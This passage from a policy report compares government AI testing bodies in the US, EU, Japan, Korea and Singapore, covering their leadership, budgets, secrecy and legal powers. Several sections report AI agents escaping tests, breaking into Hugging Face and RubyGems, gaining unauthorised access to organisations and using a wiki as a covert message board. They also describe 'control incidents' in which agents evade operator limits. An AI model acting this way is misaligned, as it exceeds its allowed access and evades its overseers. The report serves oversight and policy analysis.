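The centre can also influence developers through government purchasing. NIST lists a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Under it, the centre supports the evaluation of AI models for USAi, the government's shared platform for AI tools. A developer can refuse to have its model tested, but may then find it harder to sell it to the government. This gives the centre some leverage without a new law, though only over companies that want federal customers.

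### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre. It changed its mind while Burns was still in the process of joining, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction.

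Other accounts describe a dismissal. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of ties to Anthropic, with which it was then in dispute. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November Associated Press investigation by Garance Burke (ABC News, 2026), also describes a director hired and then fired within days. The accounts differ on whether Burns had properly started, but in all of them the department reversed its choice almost at once, and no law required it to show cause.

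The UK institute also hires from AI companies. In Washington, Burns seems to have lost the job because the president's officials were quarrelling with the AI company where Burns had worked. If they had removed Burns to avoid a conflict of interest, they might have objected to recent employment at any developer whose models the centre tests.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, as the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reports a department official as saying that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks. They had not done so when the Associated Press published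 its findings on 8 November.

Hanretty and Koop would count such rapid turnover as a sign of political influence. That is a fair reading of Burns's removal. Fall's departure is harder to interpret, since the department gave no reason for it and may have wanted only a stopgap. Either way, companies and foreign partners have had to deal with a new head every few months, and the present one also runs the rest of NIST.

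### A budget of $10 million

The centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. Most of the companies whose models both bodies test are based in the US, so the difference in funding does not reflect the amount of work available.

Congress controls the centre's funding, which has changed less than anything else about it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that lawmakers appropriated "up to" $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. This matches the institute's initial budget in 2024, although models have become far more capable and the centre now has agreements with five developers.

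OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. A company might want this because it values the tests, or because it would rather deal with one capable federal office than with many state regulators. OpenAI has its own interests at stake, but its support suggests that industry does not see the centre mainly as a threat.

### What the centre publishes and what it withholds

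In June 2026 the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the news to the Wall Street Journal, which spoke to several people familiar with the decision. According to an online tracker's summary, *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (The Standing, 2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, was among those who gave the instruction. There had been more than 40 earlier evaluations, according to the same summary. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped.

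The Associated Press is a little too broad in describing this as the centre having stopped publishing its research. The centre's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the news of the halt. The centre has also continued to issue guidance. On 24 November it asked for comments, by 22 February 2027, on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gets from using a model.

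In October the centre published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers what it calls control incidents, in which an AI agent gets round its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. It recommends that developers design controls, monitor their agents, keep evidence, shut down unwanted activity and check that it is contained before they resume. It also recommends that they notify the government and share information with the public.

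The administration seems willing to let the centre publish testing methods and reports on Chinese models, while keeping findings about leading American models private. There are legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help attackers choose a tool, and a company might withhold a model if it expected the model's weaknesses to become public. But the policy would also suit a government that wanted to protect American companies from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell which motive matters more.

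The Associated Press compares the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Buyers can read the car agency's results, so the tests have consequences even when the agency takes no action. The centre cannot set binding standards and, at present, cannot tell buyers what it found in the most widely used American models.

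### Closer to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to also report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

An earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), described a more definite plan in October. Citing the news site The Information, it said that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. About six months before that, around the time of the Burns affair, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. White House influence therefore seems to predate the informal reporting line, and it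 may help explain the order to stop publishing.

Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in the public interest. Others think that working close to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions on AI are made.

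The critics can overstate how much independence the centre had to lose. Lutnick could already redirect it and choose its head, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. NIST offered some insulation through its own management and its reputation for neutral measurement, and a direct line to the White House bypasses both. An informal line is a particular problem because it obscures who is responsible. If the centre changed a conclusion after a telephone call, Congress would first have to find out who had made the call.

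The argument from prominence is plausible in principle, since the UK institute's closeness to the prime minister got its November warning heard within a day. But authority over AI policy is less settled in the White House. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had taken his own worries about Anthropic's Mythos model to the White House chief of staff. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. He also announced a new body, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. The centre could therefore have the attention of two officials but little access to the person who makes the decisions.

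Extra money is also uncertain, because the White House can ask for it but only Congress can provide it. So far the drawbacks of the new arrangement are easier to see than its benefits, since the public reports have stopped and the budget has not grown. That could change if the president supported the centre in the next budget.

NIST would keep some ability to test AI even if the centre's leaders moved out altogether. In July it launched a separate programme, run by another division, that grades models on data it keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

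### The June order and the framework nobody has published

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI security that called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to require licences. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) explains these terms.

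The order moved evaluation towards a classified process run by national-security agencies, according to The Standing. Companies would still submit their models, but most of the results would stay secret. Reuters notes that the centre keeps some role in the framework, though it is unclear how large.

The administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. In early November, the administration nevertheless declined in a letter from Cairncross's office to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

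A classified test can be thorough, and intelligence agencies know things about attackers that NIST does not. But keeping the rules secret is harder to justify than keeping the results secret. If the rules are secret, outsiders cannot check who runs the tests, what counts as a bad result, or whether a company can release a model after getting one. A foreign institute also cannot tell where any information it shares with the centre would go.

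Trump added another voluntary arrangement in September, when he asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" as part of a safety pact. The Associated Press found that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

### How the Commerce Department took two models off the market

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed that month's order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers it already had to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use three days earlier. The models returned on 1 July.

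Export controls restrict the supply of goods and technology to foreigners for reasons of national security or foreign policy. They can be a blunt way to regulate an AI model, because restricting foreign access can make it impractical to offer the model to anyone. A company that offers a model over the internet has foreign users from the first day, and supplying controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export.

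The reasons for the decision remain disputed. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) traces the breakdown partly to personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration. A White House official said "our hands were tied" and that Anthropic could not communicate effectively, while a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem. The restrictions ended after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*.

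The government has also influenced releases without formally banning them. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the overall result a licensing system in practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that in July the administration was deciding which organisations could use some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models. Officials called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter told CNBC it was not.

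### Whether the centre gains from its department's power

The centre has no powers of its own, but it may still benefit from those of its parent, the Commerce Department. Developers now know that the department can take a product away from their customers for almost three weeks. A developer can still legally refuse when the centre asks for access to its next model, but it has a stronger reason to agree, even if the department makes no threat.

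There is little evidence for such an effect, however. The centre signed its agreements with all five developers before the export-control decision, so that decision cannot explain them. Developers may have expected some government action, but they also had the same reasons to cooperate as they did in Britain.

The centre seems to have had little influence over how the department used its power. Сизов reports that it was not central to the June dispute and was not among the federal bodies listed in Gold Eagle, the administration's programme for coordinating the response to software vulnerabilities. Lutnick, rather than the centre, announced that Anthropic's plans were good enough. The centre may have advised him privately, but a company that wanted its model back would have concentrated on persuading the secretary.

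The department's power could also make developers less candid. The American centre cannot punish a company itself, but its findings might reach an official in the same department who can. A new British regulator might have a similar effect if it relied on the UK institute's tests.

The centre would gain easier access and authority over outcomes if the department had to consider its findings. For example, a rule could require the secretary to obtain an assessment from the centre before restricting a model, and to explain any decision that departed from it. The secretary would still make the final decision, but a company would have to answer the centre's evidence as well as persuade the secretary.

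### What Congress could protect

Several proposals in Congress would give federal AI testing a legal basis. The most modest would write the existing centre into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, and Roll Call describes its terms. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote it, called its funding level "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many specialist technical staff the centre could hire.

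The other three proposals would go much further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). None had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Place of the evaluator | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's bill on the centre | NIST, as now | A legal basis and authority for $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 | House science committee approved it in June 2026 |
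| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Commerce Department | Power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Commerce Department | Approval required before release of an advanced model | Proposed, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department, with evaluators inside AI companies | Developer liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

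In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Without binding standards, the evaluator would have no fixed level of risk for judging a model. Officials could still use its findings in deciding to block a model, but they would have more room to interpret them as they liked.

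The MONITOR Act would give test results the most direct legal effect, because a developer would need approval for each advanced model. It would also put the most political pressure on the testers, since a finding could cost a company months of revenue. The SAFE AI Act would solve the access problem by putting government evaluators inside the companies. They would learn much more than visitors can in a short test, but people who work at a company every day may come to see its problems as its managers do. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and the models could be very different by then.

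A statute would protect the evaluator from abolition by executive order, and a legal duty to test would make it harder for a new secretary to change its purpose. But all four proposals would leave it in the Commerce Department, where officials reversed the choice of Burns within days. Being in Commerce does not protect the head from dismissal, guarantee that findings are published or stop the White House from setting up an informal reporting line. Congress would have to write those protections into law separately.

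Сизов reports that in July Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called instead for an independent standards organisation outside government. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. This would put some distance between the testers and the president, but it could easily leave them too close to the companies.

US law makes it difficult to protect the head of a government evaluator from dismissal. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A fixed term for an official who could block AI models might fail for the same reason. A duty to publish would be easier to defend, because the president could still dismiss the evaluator's head. Congress could require the centre to state which models it had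 tested, what it had tested them for and whether it had found a serious problem, while letting it withhold details that would help an attacker.

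## The EU AI Office: testing and enforcement in one body

The European Union has already passed the kind of law that Congress is still debating. Its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, gives the AI Office legal powers over the companies that build the most capable models. The Office has been able to use those powers only since 2 August 2026, so its record is short. That record is still the best available test of the second expectation, that statutory power makes access less dependent on goodwill and takes a long time to build.

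### A department of the European Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has no legal existence of its own. The Commission created it by decision in January 2024 within the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology. Any reference to the Office in the AI Act is legally a reference to the Commission, so a company that objects to a demand from the Office has to take the Commission to court.

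The EU also has agencies with their own management and budgets, such as ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. Since the 1950s, however, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion such agencies can receive, and deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell takes a lot of discretion. Putting the Office inside the Commission avoided that problem and allowed staff to start work before the Act became law.

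The Office's money and staff come from the Commission. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think-tank briefing from 2024, put the Office's initial budget at €46.5 million, reallocated from existing budgets. More than three months after its launch, the Office had no head of AI safety and no chief scientist, while the British and American institutes had recruited well-known researchers more quickly. To grow, it needs posts in the EU's annual budget, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to approve.

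The Office takes its political direction from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. This makes it a government unit, like the UK institute, but its mandate is much harder to change, because only the Parliament and the member states' governments can amend the AI Act. Virkkunen and the other commissioners can still decide how forcefully to use the powers the Act gives them. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy, so they have to weigh other interests, such as how the US government would respond to a fine on an American AI company.

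### From a request for documents to a recall

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber-attacks and loss of control among these risks. Article 55 requires providers of these advanced models to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

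Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the four articles that the Commission can use to enforce these duties. In the order of use, they give it five powers:

| Article | What the Commission may do | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The documents are insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
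| 93 | Require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk | Measures against a risk need serious concern based on an evaluation |
| 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Applies to the EU market only |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An evaluation under Article 92 is the closest equivalent to the tests that the British and American bodies run. The evaluators can query the model through a programming interface or ask for deeper access, including to its source code. Before an evaluation, the Commission must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

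Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission usually holds what the Act calls a structured dialogue. The provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding. Many cases will probably end this way, since negotiating a safeguard is quicker for both sides than going to court.

The 3 per cent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, which include all the leading developers. The Commission can also fine a provider for a false, incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model, even one that turns out to be harmless. A provider that ignores a first request gets a second one before it risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

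All these powers are in force in December 2026. The duties on providers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. It did not postpone the powers over general-purpose models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 as active since 2 August 2026.

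### The code of practice

The Act requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. A voluntary code of practice provides that detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

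OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to reassess risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents, and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests checking whether companies keep these commitments. This would be a good use of a small staff, because showing that a company skipped a promised review is easier than showing that its model is too dangerous.

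A weakness of the code is that companies helped to negotiate the standard that the Office now uses to judge them, and they could have refused to sign if it had been too strict. Breaking the code is also not an offence in itself, so the Commission would have to show that the company had breached the Act.

### The first four months of enforcement

So far, the Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests under Article 91 on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until it sent the requests.

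*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU. Most seem to have been about copyright and training data. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

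Virkkunen said in August that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office sent both companies formal requests after judging that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a speech in which Virkkunen said that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

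In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents using an Austrian wiki as a message board, but a spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has also admitted OpenAI failed to report an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The duty to report already applied then, although the Commission could not yet impose fines.

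The Commission's language has been stronger than its actions. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By early December it had not announced a compulsory evaluation, an order under Article 93 or a fine.

Four months is a short time for such a legal process, so the lack of a fine does not show that the Office is timid. The lack of a compulsory evaluation is stronger evidence of timidity, because the Commission can start one as soon as it finds a company's documents inadequate, and by mid-October it had found the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate. But it may still have been waiting for the companies' formal answers, or it may have doubted that the Act covered the incidents.

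### Who would do the testing

A Commission official told Soares in July that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Other counts of the safety unit are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) cites a parliamentary answer in which Virkkunen said more than 40. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff but no law to enforce. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, but they depend on the 2027 budget.

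Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, argues that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That is sensible, but even those few release models often, and the small team that runs tests also has to read companies' reports and deal with their lawyers.

Article 92 of the Act allows for this shortage by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety. Contractors can supply skills that the Commission would struggle to recruit at civil-service salaries. But many of the best evaluators also work with the developers, which makes conflicts of interest likely. The Office also still needs enough experts of its own to judge contractors' work.

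A separate scientific panel advises the Office and national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, appointed for renewable two-year terms, with no more than three from any country. Most are academics. Members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several specialists in testing advanced models. The panel can send the Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation under Article 92, but it cannot order an evaluation itself.

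The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the panel's experts warned that leading companies were building more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported. Outside experts can say this more freely than officials who need good relations with those companies. But the panel is not fully separate from the Office, since Alessandro Abate, the Oxford professor whom the Office appointed as its lead scientific adviser, was still on the Commission's list of panel members in November.

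For now, the EU also relies on evidence from elsewhere. A July 2026 paper on AI and cybersecurity, published by the Council of the EU, acknowledged that companies develop frontier capabilities mainly outside the EU. It cited the UK institute's research for the claim that models can complete increasingly long cyber tasks without help.

### Whether legal power gives better access than consent

The Act binds any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. If a developer's answer lacks detail, the AI Office can set a deadline and threaten a fine, while the UK institute can only ask again. The Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence that these powers matter, since both companies had already volunteered documents and the Office thought it needed more. But the companies' answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the formal requests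 added.

In September ENISA began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The EU had negotiated with Anthropic for five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Before the summer, Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory where necessary from August, and ENISA gained access about five weeks after that date. The approaching deadline may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, but the company had already offered access by June. Part of the delay may have occurred because the American government temporarily withdrew Anthropic's models that month.

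*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute in the same month. The refusal makes legal power look more attractive, but the comparison with the EU is unfair because Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to selected organisations when ENISA got it, while the UK institute usually wants to test a model before release. It is far from clear that the EU could demand pre-release testing either.

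The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work, and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. The Commission told Soares that the duty to reduce systemic risks starts with a model's main training run and lasts until the model is retired. Bot Mutiny reports a narrower view from another Commission official, who said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

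The Commission's two statements are compatible, because a company that intends to sell a model in the EU could have a duty to manage its risks during training even if the Commission cannot enforce that duty until later. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which gives the Commission a further argument, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and an accidental escape is hard to describe as one. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around placing something on the market, and sees no consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

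*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that the Commission could evaluate models before release. If the official's account of its policy is right, it will do so only with the company's agreement, so the EU depends on consent for pre-deployment testing much as Britain does. The threat of a recall would also have little effect if a company uses a model only internally or sells it first in the US. Pandit points out that even if a model is on sale in Europe, the provider could say it had shut the model down and moved to another one.

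Companies may also tell an enforcer only what the Act requires, a risk that a new British regulator would share. The Office can punish incomplete answers only if it knows that something is missing. For example, OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, although it had a duty to. CFG warned in a 2024 briefing that combining testing and enforcement could make it difficult to build trust with companies, and suggested that a new scientific institution could take over the safety work. As in Britain, someone would then have to decide which findings the testers pass on to the enforcers.

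Pressure from the United States could also weaken the AI Office's powers. In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The fine suggests that the Commission is willing to act against a large American company despite the political consequences. But most of the leading AI developers are based in the US, so almost any serious penalty under the AI Act would risk the same reaction, and the commissioners might prefer to settle for promises from the companies. There is no public evidence yet that they have held back a case for this reason.

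So far the AI Act has helped the EU request documents, but it has not clearly helped the EU test models. The Office's authority is clearest over models already on sale in Europe, so it could improve on this by using Article 92 to test one of them. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

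### What the Office may tell other governments

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect confidential business information, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. Each member of the scientific panel has signed a declaration of confidentiality.

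These rules allow the Office to share information with member states. A national authority investigating a high-risk AI system may need information about the general-purpose model it is built on. If the provider will not supply it, the authority can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with whatever it considers relevant. The recipient must protect the information in the same way. Article 78 also leaves authorities free to exchange warnings across borders.

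Some member states were slow to designate an authority to receive such information. According to 高, only eight had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. A national testing body, such as France's, would probably need an official role in applying the Act before the Office could share confidential findings with it.

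The Act also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality. On a plain reading, this does not cover the UK institute or the American centre, because neither has regulatory powers. The Office can discuss testing methods with them, but it would probably need a company's permission to share what it found in that company's model.

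A foreign institute also has reason to be careful about sharing information with the AI Office. If the UK institute reported a serious flaw in an American model, the developer could face a fine and might refuse to let the institute test its models again.

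## Arm's-length institutes in Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan's AI safety institute belongs to a technology agency, South Korea's to a research institute and Singapore's to a university. None is a ministry department, and none can fine a developer. They are therefore a good test of the third expectation, that distance from ministers protects a body's findings but weakens its influence over companies and foreign governments.

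### The hosts and the ministries behind them

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in December 2023. It opened on 14 February 2024 with its secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which has since changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency. In June 2024 the cabinet adopted an innovation strategy that made J-AISI Japan's central institution for AI safety, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026). The IPA has its own management, but the economy ministry and the Digital Agency supervise it. Under Japanese law the responsible minister appoints the head of such an agency and sets its medium-term goals.

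Ministries also influence the institute more directly. J-AISI (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies and five research and technology organisations as taking part in its work. A council led by the Cabinet Office handles government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's executive director handles projects. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute's work as following "policies and directives" from the Cabinet Office and the ministries.

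The executive director, Akiko Murakami, works part-time and is also an executive vice president of Sompo Holdings, an insurance group. J-AISI does not make clear in either document who appoints the director. A director with another job depends less on ministers for income, but has less time for the institute and also has a private employer's interests to consider.

J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time, and estimated that the US centre had about 60. J-AISI published no budget figure in its annual report, and in 2024 CFG had described its funding as unclear.

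South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul. At the launch, 24 companies and institutions formed a consortium around it. Its host is the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory whose president is chosen by a state research council. Kim Myung-joo, the founding director, still led the institute in June 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that the institute was short of people for international work, and treated this as a drawback of being an ETRI affiliate.

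In May 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy, designated an existing research centre as the country's AI safety institute. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University had started in June 2022 with a grant of S$50 million (about US$37 million). CFG could not establish later in 2024 how much of the grant remained.

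| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | IPA | ETRI | Nanyang Technological University |
| Opened | February 2024 | November 2024 | 2022 as a research centre, 2024 as a safety institute |
| Government bodies behind it | Cabinet Office, economy ministry, Digital Agency | Science ministry | IMDA |
| Basis | Cabinet strategy | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Designation by IMDA |
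| Main work | Guides, benchmarks and tests of released models | Research, evaluation methods, help for companies | Research on testing, safe design and the origin of AI content |

All three institutes are meant to help industry as well as test its products, so placing them outside a ministry evidently does little to separate them from industry. J-AISI aims to "drive innovation in the use of AI", and CFG noted that the Singaporean centre had to balance safety against adoption. At the Korean launch, Kim promised to help domestic companies reduce risks that might hinder their competitiveness abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*.

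### What the AI Basic Act gives the Korean institute

Of the three countries, only South Korea has written its institute into law. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the institute was set up, and the Act came into force in January 2026. It called on the science minister to establish, designate or operate several bodies, including a safety institute to study AI risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The institute therefore gained a legal basis but remained the minister's responsibility.

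According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the Act also allows fines for businesses that refuse a government inspection or disobey an order to correct a problem, although the science ministry has promised a one-year grace period before it imposes any. These powers belong to the government rather than the institute. Kim told companies at the launch that the institute was not a regulatory agency, and the Act does not seem to have made it one.

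The law could still increase the institute's influence over how the ministry uses its powers. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes an institute that will oversee assessments of safety and trust. If the ministry relies on those assessments to decide whether companies have complied, companies will have good reason to care what the institute thinks. This has hardly begun because of the grace period.

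*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that Parliament should amend Article 12 to let the institute evaluate AI systems already in use. The institute would test them in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. ITIF preferred this to singling out models by the amount of computing power used to train them, which it considered a poor guide to risk. The proposal is sensible, and ITIF's belief that it required an amendment suggests that the original article gave the institute little testing authority.

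There is no clear sign yet that the Act has improved the institute's access to models. The institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in June 2026, five months after the Act came into force. But J-AISI, which had no comparable law to support it, had signed one with OpenAI less than three weeks earlier, on 29 May. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI wanted good relations with both governments.

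Japan's own law, the AI Act of 2025, mainly promotes research and use. Under Article 16, the government can investigate matters such as deepfakes and copyright infringement, and J-AISI plans to provide technical support. In both countries, the institute supplies expertise and the government holds any legal power.

### Guides, Japanese-language benchmarks and a failed test

For its first two years, J-AISI mostly wrote guidance and brought other organisations together. In September 2024 it published a guide to red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. A revised version in March 2025 added a worked example of red teaming a system that looks up documents before it answers, from planning the attacks to writing the final report. J-AISI has also written guides on data quality and on how a company should set up the role of chief AI officer.

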